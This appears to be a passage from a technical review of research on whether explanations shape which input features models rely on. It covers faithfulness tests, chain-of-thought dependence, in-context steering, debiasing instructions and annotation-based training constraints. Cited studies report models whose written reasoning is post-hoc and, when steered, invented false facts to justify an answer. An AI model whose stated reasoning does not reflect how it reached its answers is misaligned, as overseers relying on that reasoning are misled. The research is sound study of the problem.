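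T5 passed both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing them as necessary, not sufficient, for an explanation to be faithful. Heavy noise can disrupt the answer and the explanation at the same time even if the two are unrelated. At a noise variance of 20, the model's sample output no longer contained a sensible answer or explanation.

A label and its explanation can also depend on the same input words for different reasons. Suppose the premise is about a man running and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping. A model might answer "contradiction" only because *sleeping* appears in the hypothesis, then explain that a person can't run and sleep at the same time. Masking *sleeping* would damage both the label and the explanation, so the two would be associated. But the label would not depend on the comparison with *running*, the reason given in the explanation.

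A label and its explanation are associated if they vary together or draw on the same parts of the input. The label depends on the explanation if changing the explanation while holding the input fixed changes the label. In a model that generates the label before the explanation, changing the explanation never changes the label, however strong the association.

Agreement between the two orders is no better as a test of dependence, because a model whose answers don't depend on its explanations would also answer the same way in both orders. Liang and colleagues treat matching answers as a sign that explanations are tied to the prediction. On contradictions in the image version of e-SNLI, fine-tuning raised one model's agreement from 58.1% to 93.5%. In one image-matching task, their other model nearly always chose the first image before fine-tuning, and its answers agreed 98.7% of the time but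 were right 0.8% of the time.

### Does the answer depend on reasoning written first?

Recent language models often write reasoning before they answer, so researchers can alter that text and observe the effect. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models puzzles that required two to six lookups among facts about invented words, and required them to write down the result of each lookup.

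For each step, they altered one fact so that the lookup gave a different result, and recorded the model's activations where it wrote that result. They then inserted these activations at the same step of the original run. If the step mattered, the final answer should change to the one that the altered result implied. This happened in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activations at random positions.

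Editing the written result changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the original computation used the step, because the model may reread the edited text and react to it. Their activation test may understate it, because the original word remains in the text and in the network's earlier layers. By either measure, the answers depended heavily on the written steps. The dependence was weaker in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where the activation test gave 68.4% for two lookups and 29.7% for six.

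These puzzles are hard to solve without intermediate steps. When a model can answer a question immediately, its answer often depends much less on the reasoning it writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Where a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

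Although the same models did not need the reasoning, wrong reasoning could still mislead them. When Cox and colleagues replaced the original reasoning with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about whether a statement contained an anachronism. Removing the reasoning and replacing it therefore measure different things, because a model can answer without an explanation and still change its answer when given a bad one.

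A simple classifier could often predict the final answer from a model's activations just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and on questions about social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of the deduction problems right without reasoning and 89.6% with it.

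Cox and colleagues also pushed a model's activations towards the wrong answer while it was reasoning. The model sometimes invented a fact to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In such cases, an existing leaning towards one answer shapes both the explanation and the answer, even though the model writes the explanation first.

Only part of a longer piece of reasoning may affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of the final answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models usually moved from changing guesses to one stable answer well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

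### How training changes that dependence

Fine-tuning a model on written reasoning does not necessarily make its answers depend more on that reasoning. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning and measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the largest possible fall. For GPT-4, a 2023 model, the share was 95.3% on three-digit multiplication but 0.3% on a test of logical reading comprehension. In a separate test, they added a misleading hint to the question, such as a wrong suggested answer, and measured its effect in the same way.

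In Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses lowered the average effect of the reasoning from 39.9% to 32.4% and slightly raised the effect of the misleading hint, from 36.9% to 39.4%. Fu and colleagues also compared two 32-billion-parameter models with the same origin, one tuned on instructions and the other trained to imitate the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Imitation raised average accuracy from 76% to 84% but barely changed either effect.

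Reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers had better results. Fu and colleagues counted the tasks on which the reasoning significantly affected the answer and the misleading hint did not. Two models trained at least partly by this method each met both conditions on five of six tasks, while three models trained by imitation each did so on three. Six tasks is a small number, and the models differ in more than their training. But the pattern is plausible, because imitation rewards text that resembles the example, while a reward for the answer favours reasoning that helps to reach it.

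When a model's answers do follow its reasoning, bad reasoning lowers accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks with explanations from GPT-3.5 placed before the answers. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Replacing the explanations with meaningless tokens of the same length removed the harm, so the explanations' content had caused it.

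Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that only the model trained without explanations got right. The reasoning of the model trained with explanations was illogical or off-topic in 75 cases and restated the question in 23. In the other two, its answer did not follow from its reasoning. Together with the meaningless-token test, this makes it likely, though not certain, that the explanations caused the errors. The same problem may also explain why Ludan and colleagues' smaller models lost accuracy when there was no spurious cue.

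In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) were concerned that a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning may still learn shortcuts directly from question to answer. To reduce this risk, they trained the small model to give an answer after correct reasoning and to rewrite incorrect reasoning. They also gave more weight to examples whose reasoning and answer were both easy for the model to predict.

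With Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on new questions of the kinds used in training to 69.8%, from 58.5% with ordinary training on reasoning. Accuracy also rose by 5 to 10 points on four out-of-distribution tests. Those tests did not reverse a known shortcut, so the gains could come from better reasoning even if the direct route from question to answer did not weaken.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests models on questions that resemble training questions but have the opposite answer. One training question might be whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, which they do not. The paired test question is whether the monsoon season causes both, which it does. A model that repeats the answer to the similar training question will be wrong. Other questions with the same wording have the opposite answers, so the wording alone does not indicate the answer.

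Training on reasoning steps gave higher accuracy than training on answers alone, which suggests less reliance on surface similarity. But models that wrote out their reasoning lost more accuracy when Wang and colleagues inserted irrelevant text before it. Gradually removing the reasoning steps from the training targets produced a model that lost less. This model did not have to write out its reasoning at test time, so its gains over answer-only training must have come through changes in the weights.

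## Explanations in the prompt of a large language model

The input to the classifier in the counting task named the causal integers, but the classifier still did not learn to favor them over the others. Hase and Bansal expected pretraining to teach models how to interpret explanations. This can be tested with large language models, whose pretraining data includes a great many explanations.

The test uses in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new input, and the model continues the pattern. An explanation can accompany each example, or one instruction can precede them all. The model's weights don't change, so any effect on what the model relies on lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

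Hase and Bansal describe the model as inferring an unknown task from the prompt. Suppose there are two candidate tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment and sorting them by topic. In a simplified picture,

odds of topic over sentiment = prior odds × evidence from the examples × evidence from the explanation.

If both features predict every label in the examples, the middle term is 1, so the explanation alone has to outweigh the model's existing preference. Real models may not compute anything like this, but the formula helps interpret the results.

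### Accuracy gains in large models

Early studies tested only whether explanations in the prompt improve accuracy. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* that human-written explanations improved task performance. They tested the 280-billion-parameter model that appears on Hase and Bansal's list of successes.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found that adding explanations to the prompt produced small to moderate gains on three large models of the time and larger gains on a fourth, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They also tried prompts in which each explanation follows the answer, so the model writes its own explanation too late to affect its answer. The explanations in the prompt still affected its predictions, so they can act as inputs even when the model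 writes no reasoning before its answer.

Neither result shows which features the models used.

### Two features that fit every example

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts whose examples fit more than one labelling rule. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 is a positive film review and every example labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The label the model gives to a positive restaurant review then shows which feature it follows.

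Each prompt had 16 examples, and each test set had 1,200 inputs on which the two features disagreed. Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was only pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. They ran the tests in January 2023, so the models are now old.

They tried four ways to steer a model towards an intended feature:

- **Label words:** replace 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long".
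- **Instruction:** describe the intended feature at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanation:** after each example's input, add a template sentence such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The model then writes a similar sentence about the test input before answering.
- **Conflicting examples:** replace half of the examples with ones in which only the intended feature predicts the label.

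The table gives the average percentage of test answers that followed the intended feature, and how many percentage points each method changed it by. The usual task is the one the dataset was made for, such as judging toxicity, and the alternative is a feature such as length or topic.

| Prompt | davinci, usual task | text-davinci-002, usual task | davinci, alternative | text-davinci-002, alternative |
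|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Conflicting examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

(The averages for the usual task leave out sentiment, which both models already preferred strongly.)

These results partly support Hase and Bansal's expectation. Davinci could use a reason that appeared beside each example without being trained on the task, but it made almost no use of a rule stated once at the start. Text-davinci-002 used both, so the ability to follow an instruction about features may come from later training rather than pretraining. However, the two models' pretraining data also differed.

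A conventional classifier learns from labels that contradict a shortcut. For text-davinci-002, explanations naming the alternative feature often had more effect on which feature the model relied on than changing half of the examples to contradict the shortcut.

Steering in both directions also provides the test that the two-feature model requires, in which an explanation naming one feature replaces an explanation naming the other. On comments where toxicity conflicts with the religion mentioned, text-davinci-002 followed toxicity 57.7% of the time with explanations about toxicity and 5.7% of the time with explanations about religion.

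### Features that resisted

The results differ widely between features, which the averages don't show. These are some results for text-davinci-002, again as the percentage of answers that followed the intended feature.

| Intended feature | Competing feature | Examples only | Conflicting examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | Sentiment | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
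| Length of review | Sentiment | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Final punctuation | Sentiment | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |
| Genre of text | Entailment | 34.1 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| Word overlap | Entailment | 39.2 | 51.9 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 |
| Capital letters | Toxicity | 51.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 56.3 | 52.0 |

Punctuation is the clearest failure. Eight examples whose labels could be predicted from punctuation but not from sentiment raised the share of answers that matched punctuation from 0.9% to 2.0%. With explanations, the share was 49.5%, but a model that gave every review the same answer would score 50%, so it is unclear how often the model was using punctuation.

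Si and colleagues conclude that steering works least well against a strong existing preference, which fits the punctuation result but can't explain all the results. The instruction about punctuation multiplied the model's preference, expressed as odds, by about 20, and the instruction about film or restaurant multiplied it by about 1,100. The second instruction was much stronger evidence for the model, and it also had a weaker preference to overcome. Word overlap started at 39.2%, with no strong preference against it, yet neither the instruction nor the explanation moved it much.

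Si and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising word overlap. A model that used overlap but judged it badly would also score near 50%, so the test cannot distinguish a model that detects a feature but doesn't use it from one that can't detect it reliably.

The result for capital letters may have a simpler cause. Explanations raised the share for the other alternatives to toxicity to between 88% and 96%, but barely changed the share for capital letters. The template that Si and colleagues print for this case states that the comment contains an uppercase word, whichever label it has. If the prompts used that wording, the explanation was the same for both labels and could not indicate which feature to use, aQ problem they do not mention.

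### Telling current models which feature to use

Recent studies mostly test instructions, which name a feature without explaining any particular example. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined different objects in one image so that each visual cue pointed to a different answer. For example, an image might show one object in the left half and another in the right, or one object with the name of another written over it. They asked vision-language models, which read images and text, what each image showed.

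The table gives the range across four open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The last column shows how well a simple classifier could read each type of cue from the best layer.

| Cue the question asked for | Chosen after a neutral question | Chosen after a question naming the cue | Readable from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 47–72% | 99.8–100% | 96–99% |
| Written word | 7–43% | 98.5–99.6% | 96–99% |
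| Background | 45–48% | 54–68% | at most 86% |
| Coarse detail (low frequencies) | 42–60% | 57–68% | at most 72% |
| Blue colour channel | 10–20% | 13–29% | at most 49% |

The most informative case is the written word, which Gemma-4-12B chose 6.6% of the time by default and 98.7% of the time when the question specified it. A strong preference for another feature therefore did not stop prompting from working. Prompting failed where the network did not represent the cue clearly, which supports the idea that some of Si and colleagues' resistant features were hard to detect. In one family of models, larger models were also easier to steer.

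Solved examples rarely got models to use the intended cue. Gavrikov and colleagues gave each model five images labelled by that cue and then asked it to explain the pattern. When the pattern was the written word, the models stated the rule correctly in 74–100% of their explanations but chose the written word in only 3–35% of cases, so a correct explanation was not evidence that a model would follow the rule.

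Examples in a text prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that state a false scientific rule and give examples that follow it, while the surrounding text signals that the rule is only somebody's personal theory or an unsupported revision. The prompts then ask for the real answer. Among answers that matched either the real or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In base models from the Qwen3 family, removing the examples raised this rate by about 30 percentage points, and removing the statement of the false rule raised it by about 8.

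In these prompts, a rule conflicts with known facts, which differs from a conflict between two features of an input. The prompts also never explicitly tell the model to ignore the examples. But a good explanation includes information about when a rule applies, and current models often gave that information too little weight.

### Telling current models which feature to ignore

Instructions to disregard a feature have worked less well. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, identical Japanese résumés under male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the models were told to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14, and the change was not statistically significant. Deleting the name made the two versions identical, so it necessarily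 removed almost the whole gap. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction.

Some instructions against bias work in simple prompts, but their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models. The models showed little bias in short, artificial hiring prompts. When Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions but added a company's description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates by race or gender reached 12%.

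An instruction can also change a model's answers without making them independent of the unwanted feature. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared a model's yes-or-no decisions about a person with its decisions when the prompt left out race and gender. GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" differed by 3.85 on average between the two prompts. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the average difference from its answers without that information to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24.

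Part of the increase in these distances came from a general shift towards "yes", and differences between groups mostly shrank, so the increase does not mean that the model relied more on race and gender. But some reliance remained. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when estimating its blind decision. It apparently corrected for the bias without an accurate estimate of its size.

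One plausible reason for the contrast is that "describe the left half" specifies where to find the answer, while "ignore the name" only rules something out. The model still has to judge the rest of the résumé while its activations represent the name. Karvonen and Marks got better results by finding the directions in those activations that distinguish race and gender, then setting each activation to the midpoint between the groups along them. Bias was then usually below 1% and always below 2.5%.

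### Explanations and shifted test data

For recent models, there is much less evidence on explanations than on instructions. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight examples in each prompt and tested models on data that others had designed to make common shortcuts fail. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after seeing one sample explanation per label. A second version of the prompt gave an argument for every possible label of each example, and the model had to write such arguments for the new input before choosing a label.

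These are some of GPT-4o's accuracies in per cent:

| Test data | No explanations | Explanation of the right label | Explanations of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| PAWS | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| ANLI, first round | 70.7 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| Average of all eight shifted test sets | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 |

Ordinary explanations helped on six of the eight sets. The exceptions were HANS and PAWS, where many sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in meaning. Reduced reliance on word overlap would be easiest to see on these two sets, and there was no sign of it. Explaining every label helped on PAWS, but accuracy on ordinary paraphrase questions fell from 83.7% to 78.9%.

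Because the model also wrote explanations before answering, the gains could come from more careful reasoning about each input. Honda and Oka did not vary one feature while holding the rest of the input fixed, so better accuracy on shifted data is only indirect evidence that the model changed what it relies on.

### Steering, missing facts and leaked labels

According to Hase and Bansal, an explanation can give a model information it lacks or specify the task further. Only the second is steering as this report uses the term. Both can raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy alone does not show steering.

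Si and colleagues' template explanations do almost nothing except steer the model toward a chosen feature. A sentence about an exclamation mark adds no information that isn't already in the review. The test review has no human explanation that could leak its label.

In Honda and Oka's experiment with GPT-4o, the explanations are unlikely to have produced the gains by supplying facts the model lacked, because the same model wrote the explanations and answered the questions. It was given the correct labels of the examples when it wrote the explanations, but the prompts without explanations also contained those labels.

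The stored corrections that Bang and colleagues tested worked by supplying answers, so their success is not evidence that explanations change which features a model relies on. A better test would use two groups of prompts with the same ambiguous examples, explain those examples by a different feature in each group, and check whether the model's answers to new inputs differ between the groups.

### Temporary and lasting changes

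A prompt's effect is temporary, which can be useful. The same vision-language model can describe the left half of one image and the right half of the next, and Christian and Mazor obtained truly blind decisions by sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of the model. A developer can also put the same text in every prompt, but the rest of the prompt can remove its effect, as often happened in the hiring tests.

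*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. People checked the cause of each error. Guessing would score 41% on these questions. A prompt that told models to describe possible spurious features and then avoid them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16% to 42%, and that of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38% to 52%.

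To make the change last, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new images that contained the misleading feature but had a different correct answer. Its accuracy on spurious features absent from this training rose from 35% to 78%, with no warning in the prompt. The researchers used the human diagnoses of the errors to create the training data and never showed them to the model. Fine-tuning also lowered overall performance by 14%, perhaps because the shortcuts are often right.

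Training can also make a lasting change in how a model responds to such text, while each prompt still determines which feature the model uses. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, fine-tuned language models to follow instructions about which features to use. Li and colleagues trained models on matched prompts in which the text indicated whether the examples' rule applied. This raised the rate of real answers on their test by an average of 9.2 points across four models, and also improved the models' learning from valid examples.

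## Constraining a model by the features people mark as relevant or irrelevant

Marks on training examples can change a model's weights, unlike text in a prompt. A designer can use the marks to constrain the model's attributions or its answers. A constraint on answers specifies how they should change, if at all, when part of the input is changed or removed.

### The gradient penalty

The standard constraint on attributions comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They train a classifier by minimising

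L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual label loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability ŷ to the correct class k of each example n. The last term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the parameters θ small.

The human explanation enters through the middle term. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly, so the term grows when the model is sensitive to a feature marked as irrelevant. An example without marks adds nothing to the term, so people don't have to annotate all the data.

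Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on relevant features instead. But a model that predicts with high confidence often has small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be.

The weight λ₁ sets how much the penalty counts. Developers usually choose such a setting by accuracy on held-out validation data, but this can fail here because data from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about equally large. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments.

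### Decoy digits

Ross and colleagues' main test uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade was random.

| Images | Penalty on the square | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
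| Ordinary digits | none | 96% |
| Digits with squares | none | 55% |
| Digits with squares | yes | about 96% |

This test comes close to measuring reliance because it changes the square's shade but not the handwriting. If the random shades come from the same ten values, a model that predicts from the square is wrong nine times in ten. Suppose the model without the penalty used the square on some images and classified the rest as accurately as the model trained on ordinary digits. An accuracy of 55% would then mean that it used the square on about 48% of images (this reference's own estimate). A model with 96% accuracy would have used the square on almost none.

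To test behaviour, Ross and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added four flower measurements to the records in a breast cancer dataset, so that either set of features could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81% for a model trained without the penalty, but barely changed it for a model trained with a penalty on those measurements.

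Their third result is weaker evidence. On small coloured images where two rules fit every example, the network always learned a rule about the corner pixels, and penalising the corners switched it to a rule about the top row. But they identified the rule in use from input gradients, which the penalty itself changes.

A model can satisfy the penalty and still rely on the marked feature, as the zero-gradient counterexample showed. How often this happens in practice seems to depend on the set-up. Heo and colleagues made a harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half of the image and swaps sides at random. The gradient penalty reached only 72.5% on this version.

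### Removing the rationale

*Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used highlights to constrain a classifier's answers ten years before the gradient penalty. An annotator read film reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a *contrast example*, a copy of the review without that phrase. A positive review without "the romance was enchanting" may still be positive, but a good classifier should be less confident that it is.

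Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives a review x the score w · x and calls it positive if the score is above zero. For a review with label y (1 or −1) and a contrast example v, they added the constraint

y(w · x − w · v) ≥ µ(1 − ξ).

The margin µ is the required drop in confidence. The slack ξ lets the classifier fall short of that drop in exchange for a penalty, which is useful because some highlights are poor. The constraint has the same form as an ordinary training example with features (x − v)/µ, so standard software can handle it.

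This constraint compares the classifier's score with the phrase to its score without it. If those scores stay the same, so does any violation, even if the model's attributions change. With an attribution penalty, by contrast, the loss can fall while every training answer stays the same.

The constraint doesn't mention the words nobody highlighted, however. In the bird example, code the features and the label as −1 or 1, and let removing the bird set x₁ to 0. The support vector machine then needs w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 to classify the examples with its usual margin, and the contrast examples need w₁ ≥ µ. It chooses the smallest weights that meet both conditions:

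| Required drop µ | Weight on bird | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These figures are this reference's own. A small µ changes nothing. A large µ stops the classifier from using the background, but only because the bird alone is then enough to classify the images and training favors small weights. A model trained without that constraint on its weights could rely heavily on both the bird and the background.

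A neural network might also meet the constraint by lowering its confidence when it detects that text is missing, such as half a sentence. Zaidan and colleagues avoided this because their classifier's only input was which words occurred in a review.

With the largest training set, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows that the model learned better, but not whether it relied on shortcuts.

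### Changing the irrelevant part

The perturbation training of Heo and colleagues constrains answers from the other side, through the irrelevant features. With a mask m that is 1 on those features, their loss for each example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max_ε ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where ℓ is the label loss and no entry of ε may be larger than κ. The symbol ⊙ means that the change ε applies only inside the mask. The second term is the loss under the most harmful change of that kind. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so they tried three approximations: average the loss over random changes, search for a harmful change by following the gradient, or calculate a guaranteed upper bound. The upper bound comes from passing a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer, and it works best in small networks.

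They tested these methods on the harder decoy digits, photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, and ISIC, a set of skin images in which half the non-cancerous cases show a coloured patch. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
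| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for a harmful change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Upper bound | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Upper bound and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

In the decoy test, the decoy always pointed to a wrong digit, and in the leaf test, a uniform colour replaced the background. Both tests change only the irrelevant part of the image. Heo and colleagues also used validation images with misleading decoys to choose their settings for the digit test, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut would not have such images.

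Neither the gradient penalty nor the upper bound did well alone on the digits, but combining them raised the result from about 50% to 95%. To explain the jump, Heo and colleagues compared the trained networks' gradients. The gradient penalty alone had made the network insensitive to the decoy, but also less sensitive to the digit. Its typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, yet this was still 26% of its gradient on the digit. With the upper bound alone, the gradient on the decoy was far larger (6.7) but only 5% of that on the digit. With both, the gradient on the decoy was low, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

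A constraint on attributions can also constrain the model's answers if it holds throughout a region around each training example, not only at the example itself. If the gradient on the masked features stays below δ everywhere within a distance r of the example, changing those features within that distance can move the output by at most δ × r. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient in such a region. On the original decoy digits, penalising a guaranteed upper bound on this gradient gave 97.0% average accuracy and 94.7% on the worst digit, compared with 92.2% and 85.4% for the ordinary gradient penalty.

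### Attributions and answers compared

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of constraint is *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026). The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They added a shortcut that matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The shortcut was a coloured patch in one corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Each training method used the outline of the garment as its human mask.

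Two methods constrained the network's attributions. One penalised any attribution outside the garment, and the other made the attribution map resemble the mask. The other two methods constrained the network's answers. One trained it to name the garment from a picture with everything else blanked out. The other covered the garment and required the network to give all ten classes equal probability. This is stricter than the requirement used by Zaidan and colleagues, which was that confidence should drop.

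For the test, the researchers assigned the shortcuts at random. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, while the attribution constraints raised it by at most 1.6. The constraints also increased the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points. This increase was clearest for gradient-based attributions, the kind used in training. It was weaker and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, which would be expected if the constraints had changed the attributions more than the model's behaviour.

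Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the networks the garment alone and the shortcut alone. Training on the garment alone shifted performance towards the garment most reliably, especially for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Covering the garment was the least reliable method. It sometimes made networks worse at using the shortcut, but often made them worse at recognising the garment too.

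The accuracy gains may be somewhat inflated, because the main results use the penalty strength that scored best for each method on the randomised test set itself. This favours every method over the baseline and matters most for a gain as small as 1.6 points. The shortcuts are also artificial. Still, the ranking agrees with the separate tests of garment and shortcut.

In one case, combining all four methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment and made the attributions look better, but the attributions became worse at predicting which pixels affected the network's answer. Dembinsky and colleagues think training shifted the attributions towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

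### Matching the features of the highlighted region

The feature matching of Tao and Shokri alternates between two steps:

1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Blank out everything except the highlighted region and compute the network's features for what remains. Then adjust an extra layer so that the features of the full image, after passing through it, resemble those of the region.

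If the match were exact, the part of the network that chooses the label would receive the same features with or without the rest of the image, so the rest could not affect the answer. In practice the match is approximate, and Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they cannot force a model to use only the right reasons. They separate the steps because the gradients of a label loss and an explanation loss can point in opposite directions and cancel out.

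Besides the triangles and pentagons, they drew simple foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, all with rectangular bodies. The highlights covered a distinctive part of each head. They then tested the networks on heads without bodies. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks.

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
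| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

To compare the methods on spurious data, Tao and Shokri added small squares to the training images, in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. They marked the triangles similarly and used red and green squares to mark two species of real birds. On test images without squares, feature matching was the most accurate method for all three datasets at every training size.

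Removing the squares is a milder test than moving them to the wrong side, because a network that used both the head and the square would lose one cue but would not be misled. The experiments also used very small networks, so it is hard to know how well the method would scale.

Feature matching made networks from repeated training runs give the same answer more often. With 100 images of foxes and cats, they agreed 92.4% of the time, compared with 58.9% for networks trained on labels alone and 47.0% for those trained with the gradient penalty. A shared shortcut could produce such agreement, but the feature-matched networks were also more accurate on the altered images.

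Tao and Shokri add that if people already know the spurious feature, removing it from the training data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it. The results with garments support this, at least where a mask can separate the spurious feature from the relevant ones.

### Why a constraint can reduce the need for labels

Pukdee and colleagues' theory covers constraints on a model's attributions as well as its answers. An explanation constrains a functional g(h, x), which takes a model h and an input x and returns a value, such as the gradient of h at x. A person supplies a set C(x) of acceptable values. For the gradient penalty, C(x) contains the gradients that are zero on the masked features.

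A loss φ(h, x) is zero when the property is acceptable and can be positive when it isn't. Its average over new inputs must not exceed the tolerance τ, so a model may violate the constraint on some of them. From the smaller hypothesis class that remains, H_τ, training picks the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples. With k explained examples, the main theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

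error of the chosen model ≤ error of the best model in H_(τ−ε) + 2R_n(H_(τ+ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n).

R_n measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on n examples. A smaller class fits random labels less well, so its R_n is lower. The allowance ε accounts for people having explained only k examples.

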